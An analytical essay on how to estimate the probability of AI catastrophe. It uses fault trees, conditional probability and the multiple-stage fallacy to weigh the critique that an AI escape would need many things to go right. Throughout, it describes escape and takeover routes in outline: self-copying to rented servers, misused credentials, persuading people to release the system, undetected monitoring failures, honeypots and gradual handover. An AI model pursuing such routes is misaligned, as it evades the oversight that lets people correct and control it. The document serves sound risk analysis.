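# How many engineering failures an AI catastrophe would need, and how to weigh them

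## The critique: an escape would need many things to go right

In this debate, an AI catastrophe means that AI systems kill most people or permanently take control of the world from humanity. Many accounts of how this could happen involve an *escape*, in which an AI system acts outside the computers and permissions its developer set for it. For example, it might copy itself to a rented server or log in with a password it was never meant to have.

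People who work on AI disagree a great deal about how likely these scenarios are. Some sceptics set aside whether an AI would ever try to escape and focus on what an escape would require in practice. They argue that these scenarios have many *conditions*, meaning things that must hold for a given scenario to end in catastrophe, and that engineering experience gives us reason to doubt several of them.

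### Software in a place nobody tested it

The critique starts from programmers' common experience that a program that runs well on its author's machine can fail on another with less memory, a stricter firewall or an older version of some component. Developers run the program on the new machine, read the error messages and fix what broke. An escaped AI system could hit the same kinds of failures without developers to fix them, because it would be running somewhere they hadn't prepared for, and contacting them for help would reveal the escape.

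Three kinds of fault make the point concrete. A *crash* happens when a program hits an error it cannot handle and stops: a word processor vanishes mid-sentence and takes the unsaved page with it. A *deadlock* is a standstill in which each of several processes waits for something another one holds. Four cars that reach a four-way stop at the same moment, each driver waiting for the car on the right, are in a deadlock. *Data corruption* is an unintended change to stored or transmitted data, as when a phone dies while copying a photo and the picture later opens with its lower half grey. (This list of three has no identifiable author.)

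Corrupted data, crashes and deadlocks could all plausibly hit an AI that tried to copy itself. A trained model is stored as a huge file of numbers, "billions upon billions" of them according to the online essay *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*. The file has to arrive intact, or the copy is corrupt. The new computer needs enough memory, or the program crashes on loading. If several copies share files or accounts, they can deadlock. Corruption may be harder to notice than a crash, since a model with a few damaged numbers might still start but give worse answers.

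Engineers sometimes get a complicated new thing to work the first time, but how they do it arguably helps the critic, because an AI preparing an escape in secret would have to do without most of their process. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes that process (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). Engineers build models of the system that include the probability and consequences of component failures, then compare those models with detailed simulations and laboratory tests. A space project might shake the hardware, spin it in a centrifuge, and expose it to vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. The tests are meant to produce enough data to reveal anything the models left out.

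A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* also raises a worry specific to AI, that it is extremely hard to get anything involving AI to even 99% accuracy and that AI tends to be very sensitive to changes in the kind of situation it faces. Claims like this go out of date quickly, so the 99% figure deserves little weight. The point about sensitivity is more useful, because an escape would be a new situation for the AI. In *The bullseye framework*, the pseudonymous writer titotal similarly expects AGI to be especially flawed at things nobody built it to do.

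The critique gets stronger as a scenario demands more of the AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AGI will probably kill everyone, published *AGI Ruin*, which includes a scenario where an AI designs microscopic machines that kill all humans at once. *Contra EY* appeared a week later and broke that plan into engineering steps. The AI has to design proteins that can form a tiny factory, adapt the design to the protein printers that take orders over the internet, and then design self-replicating, solar-powered "bacteria" that the factory can actually build. Nobody has done any of this before, so the critique's expectation that first attempts fail fully applies. One person who replied to *Contra EY* agreed that even an AGI would need many failed experiments to invent an important technology, but was unsure it would have to run them as slowly as humans do. *The Machines will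 Stumble*, an article in the trade publication Manufacturing Technology Insights, is similarly sceptical about self-improvement, arguing that even machines smarter than people would find it very hard to reach "breakaway", the point where they can quickly create still smarter versions of themselves.

Copying a file to a server is a much simpler task than any of these, so a strong argument that the protein factory would fail may be weak when applied to the copying.

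### Two claims that get run together

The critique contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

The critique contains two claims about what an escape would require. The first is that the AI must operate without faults. The second is that a series of ordinary human and technical failures must line up at the developer without anybody noticing in time. For example, someone might leave a network setting wrong, and the person on duty might dismiss an alert as noise. To assess the first claim, you would look at how reliably AI systems carry out long tasks in unfamiliar settings. The second depends on the developer's monitoring, staffing and habits, which you could study without knowing anything about the AI's abilities.

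"Free of faults" is too strong a requirement. Nearly all working software has bugs. An escape only needs to avoid faults serious enough to stop it, which is more probable than having no faults at all. A critic who assumes the stronger requirement will underestimate the scenario's probability.

The two claims are also in tension. Both rest on the premise that complex systems break, but a *safeguard* (any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful action by an AI system) is usually a complex system too. A bug in the developer's monitoring makes an escape more likely, just as a bug in the AI's copying script makes it less likely, so the critic can't count on software failing for the AI and then assume that the alarms work. The critic can fairly reply that the monitoring may have run for months in the setting it was built for, with people on hand to repair it, whereas the escape script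 is running for the first time. That gives the developer an advantage, but its size depends on how well the developer maintains the monitoring.

People who worry about AI often start from the same premise as the engineering critic and reach the opposite conclusion. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* treats the bugs in ordinary software as a reason for alarm, because researchers understand the inside of a trained model even less well than a normal program. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* is the developers' attempt to make a powerful system safe, while the critic is talking about the AI's attempt to get out. Both expect first tries to go badly, and both could be right because they are describing different attempts.

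Commenters on an older LessWrong post, *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, disagreed about whether bugs in early AI would be reassuring. The post was about classes that Geoff Anders of Leverage Research taught in spring 2011. One commenter predicted that the first "seed AI", a system meant to improve itself, would almost certainly crash quickly, and that its builders would get many crippled versions before a dangerous one. Someone replied that this was terrible news, because if the code is that buggy, the first version whose intelligence works is very unlikely to have the right goals too. Another participant expected testing tools to improve enough to make such machines debuggable. So bugs might delay a working system, but they don't obviously make it safer.

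### The engineering professional on LessWrong

A critic bluntly states the claim about the AI's own faults in another LessWrong comment thread, *To play devil's advocate is increasing everyone's appreciation of the risk*. The thread is under a May 2017 post in which a user called Val asked how to make the public aware of how difficult it is to build a friendly AI. The critic claims to be an AI researcher and an "engineering professional" who manages a team writing safety-critical software.

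Nobody can check the author's credentials, so the argument has to be judged without them. The comments came from an account called username2, and another participant pointed out at the time that anyone could have written them. The account seems to have had several users. *All of username2's Comments + Replies* includes a comment addressed to "Fellow username2s" and others that claim a job in statistical consulting, a career as a serial entrepreneur and more than fifty peer-reviewed papers.

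The critic argues against a *hard takeoff*, a very rapid climb by an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The critic says nearly every engineering project shows that things don't work on the first try. A runaway AI would get stuck in a "silly loop" or crash in a complex environment, and a human debugger would have to get it working again each time. The critic therefore considers a successful first-try takeoff "not even worth thinking about", about as likely as the Large Hadron Collider creating black holes. As a test, the critic proposes that developers place honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave, which trap the AI if it takes them) in the simulated environments where they build and test their systems, and start designing safeguards if a prototype takes one of these opportunities. Until then, the critic thinks, safety work resembles designing safety equipment for giant passenger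 balloons in the 17th century, which would be useless once aeroplanes arrived.

One reply was that a human-level AI doesn't need a human debugger, because another instance of the same AI can debug it. The critic compared this to a paranoid schizophrenic being treated by a copy of himself, who would have the same illness. This objection assumes that whatever broke the program also broke its ability to find the problem. That is true of some flaws but not of most everyday bugs, since human programmers regularly fix their own mistakes with the same brains that made them.

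Another reply, which seems more damaging to derivative versions of the critique, is that the main arguments for AI risk never needed a hard takeoff on the first try. Even if the critic is completely right about first-try takeoffs, that rules out only one kind of scenario. The same participant added that an AI that avoids a harmful action at first may stop avoiding it after modifying itself a lot, which also limits how much an early honeypot test can reassure us.

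Vaniver, another LessWrong user, argued that the pieces of a dangerous system already existed separately. AI systems take actions that score well on their reward functions, those functions can fail to capture what the programmers wanted, and people may give AI systems control over important things, or the systems may take it. Vaniver's example was a program that reasons about code, finds security holes in important systems and takes control of them. He knew of none that could do this at the time, but saw no reason to think it would always be impossible to write one. The critic accepted that AI software would misbehave, but said that society already has tools for dealing with buggy software, such as testing, regulation, liability law and insurance. The critic wanted a repeatable experiment showing that misbehaviour could scale up to the destruction of humanity.

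Another participant complained that the critic was claiming too much, because expecting things to play out in one particular way requires more confidence than preparing for several ways they might. This seems right, especially of the black-hole comparison. The critic gives no list of conditions and no probabilities, only a professional's sense that the thing won't work. That sense is some evidence, but it hardly seems enough to justify "not worth thinking about".

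### Conjunctions, and the numbers that go into them

Turning the critique into a calculation takes four ideas from probability theory.

A *conjunction* is several conditions all holding, and a *disjunction* is at least one of them holding. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum topic page, explains that a disaster that needs several conditions together is never more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster that any one of several conditions can cause is never less probable than the most probable of them. The page's examples are Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, in which six conditions must all be true, and Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions is enough. It also notes that both are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B hold together, or if C holds alone.

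*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Two events have *independence* when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The rule for a conjunction uses the conditional probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

This reduces to multiplying the probabilities of A and B only when the two are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer leaves a network setting wrong with probability 10%, and that the engineer on duty ignores an alert with probability 20%. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 2%. If instead the engineer ignores the alert 60% of the time when the setting is wrong, perhaps because the whole team is rushed that week, the probability of both is 6%. The probability of at least one is 10% plus 20% minus the overlap, which is 28% in the first case and 24% in the second.

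The table shows the probability that every condition on a longer list holds, assuming the conditions are independent and equally likely. These figures are also illustrative and don't come from any source.

| Probability of each condition | 5 conditions | 10 conditions | 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

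With twenty conditions, the probability of an escape ranges from negligible to quite high, depending on the probability of each condition in the left-hand column. The number of conditions is therefore weak evidence against an escape until someone attaches probabilities to them. To get the overall probability down to one in a million, the critic would need about 130 conditions at 90% each, or nearly 1,400 at 99% each.

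Most of the disagreement should therefore be about what probability each condition deserves, and "things fail the first time" doesn't settle that. A discussion under *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?* compares the problem to satellite launches, which had mistakes early on but have mostly had none since. The protein factory looks like the early launches, and 50% per step might be too high. But people constantly move files and start programs on rented servers, with public instructions, so a capable system escaping this way for the first time is closer to a routine launch. A critic who puts both kinds of step at 50% is making roughly the mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, where multiplying badly chosen probabilities for many stages gives a misleadingly low answer.

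The result also depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent. If twenty conditions each have a 99% probability, the probability that all of them hold is at least 80% even if they aren't independent, because the individual chances of failure add up to only 20%. If each has a 50% probability, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The one-in-a-million figure depends on all twenty being independent.

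## Listing the conditions a catastrophe needs, and the other routes to it

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe starts with listing the conditions it needs, and whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the estimate. A critic can make the catastrophe look improbable by adding conditions it doesn't need, and someone who is worried can make it look probable by adding *routes* (sequences of events that lead to the catastrophe) that overlap or all depend on the same thing. Safety engineers lay out such lists in a way that makes both mistakes easier to spot.

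### A fault tree for an escape

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways one unwanted outcome could happen. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, and the aviation and nuclear industries later adopted it. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome at the top, its immediate causes beneath it, and the causes of those beneath them, stopping at events that don't seem worth breaking down further.

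Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect the levels. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything beneath it happens, so it stands for a conjunction. An OR gate needs only one of the things beneath it to happen, so it stands for a disjunction.

Suppose the outcome at the top is that you oversleep, which happens if your phone alarm doesn't ring AND your partner doesn't wake you. The alarm doesn't ring if the battery is flat OR the phone is muted. A *cut set* is any set of failures that is enough to cause the outcome. A *minimal cut set* is one that would no longer be enough if you removed any failure from it. The two here are a flat battery plus a partner who doesn't wake you, and a muted phone plus a partner who doesn't wake you. All three failures together are also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because you would still oversleep with only one of the phone problems.

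Here is a simple tree for an escape that ends in catastrophe. It is an illustration, and other people would draw it differently. All six of these have to happen:

- An AI system tries to act outside the permissions its developer set.
- It gets out, through a technical weakness OR by talking a person into letting it out.
- It keeps running for as long as its plan needs.
- Nobody able to stop it does so in time, because nobody notices OR the people who notice don't act OR they act too late.
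- It gains the means to do enormous harm, through cyberattacks OR biological weapons OR the manipulation of people.
- The rest of the world fails to contain the harm or recover from it.

The tree has eleven events at the bottom, but a catastrophe needs only six of them, one from each line. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations, or minimal cut sets. All eighteen share three events: the AI tries, it keeps running, and the world fails to contain the harm. Preventing any one of these three blocks all eighteen sets, so they should not be counted as eighteen separate routes to catastrophe.

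The AI's successes count as failures in this tree because the outcome at the top is bad for people. The engineering critic starts from the opposite tree, which has "the escape fails" at the top and an OR gate beneath it, so a crash, a deadlock or corrupted data would each be enough to stop the escape. Negating a tree swaps its AND and OR gates, so the escape succeeds only if none of the three faults occurs. The logic is valid, but it relies on each fault being enough to stop the escape.

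### Could it still happen without this?

If the catastrophe could still happen without one of the conditions on the list, that condition doesn't belong under the AND gate, at least as worded.

The condition "the program never crashes" fails this test, because a program can crash, restart and carry on. The table applies the test to some conditions a critic might list.

| Condition as listed | Could the catastrophe still happen without it? | Wording that passes |
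|---|---|---|
| The program never crashes | Yes, if something restarts it | No crash ends the escape for good |
| Copies of the program never deadlock | Yes, if one gives up waiting, or another copy carries on | No deadlock stops every copy for good |
| No data is corrupted | Yes, if the damage is slight or the system fetches the file again | A usable copy exists |
| Nobody notices | Yes, if people notice and do nothing, or act too late | Nobody able to stop the system does so in time |
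| The AI copies itself to an outside server | Yes, if it does the harm from its developer's machines | The AI's actions have large effects outside |
| The AI is better than people at everything | Yes, if it is good enough at something dangerous | The AI has the abilities this particular plan needs |

Each wording on the right is broader than the one on the left, so it is at least as probable. For example, someone might give "the program never crashes" a probability of 30% and "no crash ends the escape for good" 90%. The first three rows also describe the same condition, that a working copy keeps running, which is the third line of the tree. The critic's three engineering conditions can therefore be replaced by a single, more probable condition.

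The critic can sometimes repair a condition that fails. A crash that destroys the only copy ends an escape, and one that fills the developer's logs with strange error messages might lead someone to investigate. The second crash matters because it helps people stop the AI, so it belongs on the fourth line, and the critic shouldn't count it again on the third.

"Nobody able to stop the system does so in time" is a necessary condition almost by definition, since the route to catastrophe would end if somebody did stop it in time. The critic can still reasonably rely on this condition, because plenty of people would want to stop an escaped AI, and the disagreement is only about whether they could.

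Sienicki and Sienicki give one reason for doubt in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), which sorts the ways AI could do permanent damage to humanity. They accept that switching off a model on known machines is often practical and effective. But people first have to recognise the danger, find every part of the system that contributes to it, and have the authority to act. Other copies may keep running after one stops, and a shutdown doesn't undo harm that has already spread to other systems. An organisation that depends on the system may also hesitate to turn it off. Stopping a dangerous system therefore requires several abilities, and a developer might have only some of them.

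### Splitting one condition into three

Splitting the merged condition back into three separate engineering faults can go badly wrong, even though smaller questions seem easier.

Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that the copied program runs. Someone then asks you for the probability of no crash, of no deadlock, and of no data corruption. You don't know much about any of these, and 70% sounds like a fair guess for each. Multiplying the three guesses gives 34%, so your estimate has nearly halved even though you have learned nothing new about the program.

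If "the program runs" means that none of the three faults happens, the three probabilities have to multiply to 60%. The second has to be the probability of no deadlock *given* no crash, and the third the probability of no corruption *given* neither of the others. Probabilities of 80%, 90% and 83% would work, for example. If all three were equal, each would have to be about 84%, well above the 70% that sounded fair. Conditional probabilities can be this high partly because avoiding one fault is evidence about the others, since a program that hasn't crashed is probably running on a machine that suits it.

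Splitting the conditions more finely makes this worse, so someone who wants a low estimate can get one by dividing them further, even if each guess looks reasonable.

Splitting can sometimes improve an estimate. When the two methods give 60% and 34%, either number could be wrong. Thinking about the parts may have reminded you of a fault you had forgotten, in which case 60% was too high and you should be able to name the fault. If your only reason for the lower number is that three 70% estimates multiply to 34%, the original estimate is probably better.

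### The reply that there are other routes

Even a carefully repaired list of conditions covers only one route to catastrophe. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) agrees with critics that the familiar story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, has a lot of specific details. But he replies that other things could happen too, and any of them could be bad. If A, B and C would each lead to disaster, showing that A is improbable doesn't tell you much about the total probability of disaster.

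Sotala builds his alternative scenarios by varying the answers to a few questions: how large an advantage over people the AI gets, how capable it is when it stops cooperating, where that capability comes from, how it comes to act on its own, and whether there is one AI or several. In one scenario, which he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems turn on people early, despite poor odds, because waiting would let a stronger rival act first. This scenario is a difficulty for the engineering critic because society suffers catastrophic damage before it contains the attempts, even though most of them fail.

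He also questions whether an AI would need to be superintelligent. It would need to be good enough at whatever the harm involves, such as cyberattacks or manipulating people, but could be mediocre at everything else.

This reply has two limits. First, Sotala sets a lower bar for a catastrophe. He counts any disaster that seriously damages human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people, which falls far short of killing most people or permanently taking control of the world. He argues that a disaster of that size could weaken institutions and so make a later failure of control worse, but this adds a step that needs its own probability. Some of his scenarios therefore don't reach the top of the tree for the larger catastrophe.

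The second limit is that each scenario still depends on multiple conditions all being met. The desperate-AI scenario needs several developers to build dangerous systems, those systems to defect early, and their attacks to do great damage before anyone contains them. Sotala's argument puts an OR gate above several AND gates, so a critic can still challenge the conditions under each AND gate but has more scenarios to address.

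### Routes that need no escape

The most important alternatives for this debate are the ones in which the AI never escapes. Sotala lists escape as one of three ways an AI could come to act on its own. In the second, people release it deliberately, perhaps to make money or keep up with competitors, or because they believe it is safe or feel that they owe it freedom. Criminals might release one for their own purposes, and so might someone close to death with little left to lose.

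In the third, the AI stays confined but is in control anyway. Sotala imagines an AI that only advises a company. The managers still formally make every decision, but the advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

He also describes a gradual takeover, in which companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems. The systems are narrow tools at first, and upgrades later make some of them generally intelligent. People know this is risky, but by then the systems are profitable and effective, and a great deal depends on them.

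Most of the engineering conditions don't apply to these routes. The critique of escape relied on an AI having no developers to repair it on an unfamiliar machine. In a gradual handover, the owners install the system, watch for crashes and pay engineers to fix them. Bugs may slow the handover or embarrass the company, but they don't end it, and each repair makes the system a bit more dependable. The condition that nobody notices doesn't apply either, since everyone can see the handover happening.

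But other conditions replace them. A handover would probably take years, and people would have many chances to change their minds. They would have to keep choosing not to reverse it until they no longer could in practice. Societies delegate many kinds of important work to specialists and machines without permanently losing control. So a critic who can no longer argue from crashes can still make a decent political argument, that people tend to resist losing power. Supporting that argument requires evidence about institutions, though, which a programmer's experience of software failing on new machines doesn't provide.

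### The October 2026 paper

The main division in Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is between routes to catastrophe that involve an acute disaster and routes that don't. The paper considers three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and *disempowerment*, in which people survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over the future.

In the first route, something hazardous involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, a worldwide disaster follows, and people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. In the second, authority passes to AI systems, human influence declines, and people lose any realistic way to regain it. The paper treats both sequences as illustrations. Steps can merge or be skipped, and each route can contribute to the other.

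The probabilities fit together like this, with D for the worldwide disaster and E for any of the three permanent outcomes:

P(E) = P(D) × P(E given D) + P(E without D)

Suppose the disaster has a 10% probability, one in ten such disasters would end in a permanent outcome, and a permanent outcome without any disaster has a 2% probability. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper gives none. The risk of a permanent outcome through the disaster is then 1%, and the total risk is 3%. Showing that the disaster was impossible would lower the total by a third, to 2%.

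The paper also lists separate factors for each of four mechanisms that could contribute to either route. An AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend is more dangerous if it can act without supervision, keep operating and plan around opposition. Someone who misuses an AI needs much less from it, because the person supplies the plan. The other two mechanisms are failures inside organisations and competition that pushes developers to deploy too early. Weak safeguards and access to the outside world appear in all four lists.

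Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to multiply all these factors together, for the same reason that each condition needs testing. A zero anywhere makes a product zero, so multiplying assumes that every factor is necessary, which is often false. An AI with no internet connection can still cause harm if people act on what it writes. Containment can fail without a technical escape, for example because operators gave the system broad access for convenience.

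They also describe a series of barriers. In one possible sequence, the developer fails to give the AI the right goals, and then testing, containment, governance, intervention and recovery all fail too. A catastrophe doesn't require all six failures, so a critic couldn't calculate its overall probability by multiplying six numbers. For example, good testing would often help, but testing might work perfectly and reveal the danger, and the developer might deploy the system anyway.

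The paper doesn't estimate how probable any of this is. Its scoring formulas are placeholders with no measurements behind them, so it can't settle a disagreement between someone at 1% and someone at 50%. Parts of it support the critic. It argues that every step needs its own evidence, and that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much easier than showing that nobody would survive or that people could never rebuild. An argument for extinction has to account for people living all over the world in very different conditions.

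### When survival is the narrow target

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, makes a stronger disjunctive claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022). He argues that survival requires a long list of conditions, and he puts the probability of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival is the narrow target, though people kept telling him that catastrophe sounded like one.

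His list has three parts. First, the state of the world has to allow a good outcome, which includes a leading organisation knowing a workable plan and having enough time to carry it out. Second, the technical work has to succeed, with researchers seeing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Third, the organisation that builds AGI has to behave well internally. For example, its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

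Soares, who has warned other people about the multiple-stage fallacy, says he can't multiply the low probabilities on his own list because the items are correlated. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He also accepts that some items can substitute for others, as when a very good technical solution makes up for poor coordination. His pessimism therefore rests mostly on his judgement that humanity isn't competent enough and won't become so quickly. He supports that judgement mainly with examples such as the US government's early response to COVID. Those examples seem relevant, but they are far from establishing 90%.

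The necessity test works on this list too, but the question becomes whether humanity could survive without a given item. The writer titotal pointed out in a comment on the post that Soares's model rests on an unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat us. If such an AI might fail, then people could miss a lethal problem, build a misaligned system and still survive. The engineering critic's crashes and deadlocks are ways it might fail, so the model leaves out the subject of the critique.

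Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that humans are intellectually weak opponents. One of his examples was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed thousands of years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He calls this a strong hint rather than a proof, but it seems weaker than that as an answer to the engineering critic. Go has fixed, fully known rules, and the program could lose any number of practice games without consequence. An escaping AI would face machines it hadn't seen before and people who might react to its mistakes.

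### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival, but they say that any one of four "survival stories" is enough, so doom requires all four to fail. In *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment*, powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. In *oversight*, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

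In fault-tree terms, this puts an AND gate beneath doom, where Soares's list puts something close to an OR gate. Both can be right, since much of Soares's list describes what alignment would take, and alignment is only one of the four stories. It may be enough for one story to succeed, even if alignment needs many things to go right. Whether someone finds this reassuring probably depends on how much they expect from the other three.

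Cappelen and colleagues handle the multiplication properly. Each probability is the chance that a story succeeds given that the earlier ones have failed, so the calculation doesn't assume independence. They work through several sets of numbers:

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
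| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The paper has two slips. For someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, it puts the chance of doom between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75 to the fourth power). It also claims that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of doom to the optimist's. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and about 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

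Cappelen and colleagues conclude from figures like these that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. If you think there is at most an 80% chance that either plateau happens, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the risk of doom under 5%, you need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us in that case. They think their objections to each story make that much confidence hard to justify.

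This method is useful because it makes sceptics say what they expect to happen. Someone who finds doom stories speculative has to pick a survival story, and those are speculative too. But the definitions matter when comparing the numbers with anyone else's. The paper covers the next few thousand years, and its definition of "doom" includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, though not AI merely holding political power. A critic who thinks an escape in the next ten years would fail doesn't necessarily disagree with the paper.

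The estimated chance of doom also depends on the choice of four survival stories. The paper allows for others, and an obvious fifth for the engineering critic is that powerful AI systems try to destroy us but keep failing. If a moderate optimist gives this story a 50% chance after the other four have failed, the chance of doom drops from 6.25% to 3.1%. At 90%, it drops to 0.6%. Neither example comes from the paper. Anyone can lower the estimate by inventing more survival stories, just as anyone can lower the estimated chance that a program runs by inventing more faults.

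The paper mentions something like the fifth story, but treats it as incredible good luck that would have to recur again and again. The critic would object to calling it luck, because it is normal for complicated plans to fail. That objection seems fair for the first few attempts by an early system, but it's much less convincing over thousands of years of attempts by systems that the paper assumes are extremely powerful.

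### When the routes pile up

The reply that there are many routes to catastrophe can mislead in the same way as the critique it answers. If someone lists enough routes and gives each a small probability that nobody would bother to dispute, the total can be large.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 2%. The chance that at least one happens is 18%. If each probability is 1% instead, the total is under 10%. Going from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the total, but hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart for an event like this.

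The routes also probably aren't independent. Many of them need the same thing to happen first, such as somebody building a highly capable AI with goals its developers didn't intend. If this shared condition has probability 25%, and each of the ten routes has probability 8% once it holds, then each route still has an overall probability of 2% (25% × 8%), but the chance of at least one is now 14%.

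The gap grows as the list gets longer. Fifty independent routes with a 2% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If the fifty routes share the condition, that chance is just under 25%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 25%. A long list therefore does little to answer a critic who doubts the shared condition, though it is a better answer to one who accepts the condition and doubts one particular escape plan.

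Dependence between routes can also raise the total probability, when closing one route opens another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of limiting access to the most advanced models to governments or trusted parties, which could reduce some risks while making it easier for a few people to concentrate power. But such effects can't add much for ten routes at 2% each. If no two could happen together, the total would be 20%, only slightly above the 18% for independent routes. If they always happened together, it would be 2%. When each route is improbable, assuming independence puts the total close to the highest it could be.

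Some lists count the same route twice under different names. An AI adviser whose company always obeys it and a gradual handover of decisions to AI could easily be the same events, described from inside one company and from outside. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) points out that his ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage aren't mutually exclusive, since an AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to become far more powerful. Adding up their probabilities would therefore count some futures more than once. A good way to check whether a route is separate is to imagine that every other route on the list is blocked. If the route couldn't happen then, it isn't separate.

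An OR gate also requires each item under it to be enough by itself to cause the catastrophe. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* says in its abstract only that any one of several things going wrong *could* lead to disaster. Each of those failures leads to disaster only if further conditions hold, so the item under the gate has to be the failure together with those conditions.

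MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the bolder claim that AGI has many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough for it to quickly outperform people at science and engineering. Even if that is true, these advantages make only one condition more probable, that the AI becomes capable enough. The critic's doubts about the other conditions remain.

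A list of routes can be fixed in much the same way as a list of faults. Whatever the routes share goes into the tree once, above the OR gate and joined to it by an AND, and the OR gate covers only what differs between them. In the example with ten routes, people would then argue mostly about the 25%, which is more useful than arguing about whether there are ten routes or fifty.

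## Giving each condition a probability, given the ones before it

Once the conditions are on a list, each one needs a probability, and that probability should assume that every condition before it held. For four conditions, the *chain rule* gives the probability that they all hold:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The first four conditions in the fault tree for an escape are that the AI tries to act outside its permissions (A), that it gets out (B), that it keeps running for as long as its plan needs (C), and that nobody able to stop it does so in time (D).

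P(A) is the chance of an attempt. P(B given A) is the chance that the AI gets out once it has tried, so doubts about whether an AI would ever try shouldn't lower it. For P(C given A and B), the system was good enough to find a way out, which is some evidence that it can also get software working on an unfamiliar machine. For P(D given A, B and C), the same system has been running outside for weeks and the developer hasn't stopped it, which is a reason to trust the developer's monitoring less than at the start.

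This can change the answer a lot. Suppose the first three factors multiply to 5%. Someone thinking about D in isolation might give it 10%, because the developer pays people to catch this sort of thing. After properly imagining an AI that has been loose for a month, the same person might say 50%. The joint probability is 0.5% with the first answer and 2.5% with the second.

The conditions can go in any order, because P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B). Following the order of events is usually easiest, but trying another order is a quick way to check the guesses. If the two products differ, at least one of the guesses is wrong.

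### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%, roughly the product of six 50% chances. Trump won the nomination the following year.

Yudkowsky made this his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, which combines three mistakes:

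- **Too little updating.** People estimate the later stages using the beliefs they hold today, instead of the beliefs they would hold after seeing all the earlier stages happen.
- **Missing alternatives.** People treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
- **Middling probabilities.** People avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to make the list longer.

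Yudkowsky suspected that Silver's mistake was updating too little. Silver had probably pictured Trump collecting delegates in the spring of 2016 while still thinking of him as the candidate of 2015. Yudkowsky thinks people do this even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

An invented example shows how big the update can be. Suppose that in 2015 you were 90% sure that Trump was a passing fad, who would have a 30% chance of surviving each stage, and 10% sure that he was a serious contender, who would have a 90% chance. You would give him a 36% chance of surviving the first stage. If he survived three stages, you should be 75% sure that he was a serious contender, and his chance of surviving the next stage would also be 75%. Multiplying by 36% for every stage would therefore badly underestimate his chance of surviving them all.

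Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had multiplied together the chances of many things going right, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

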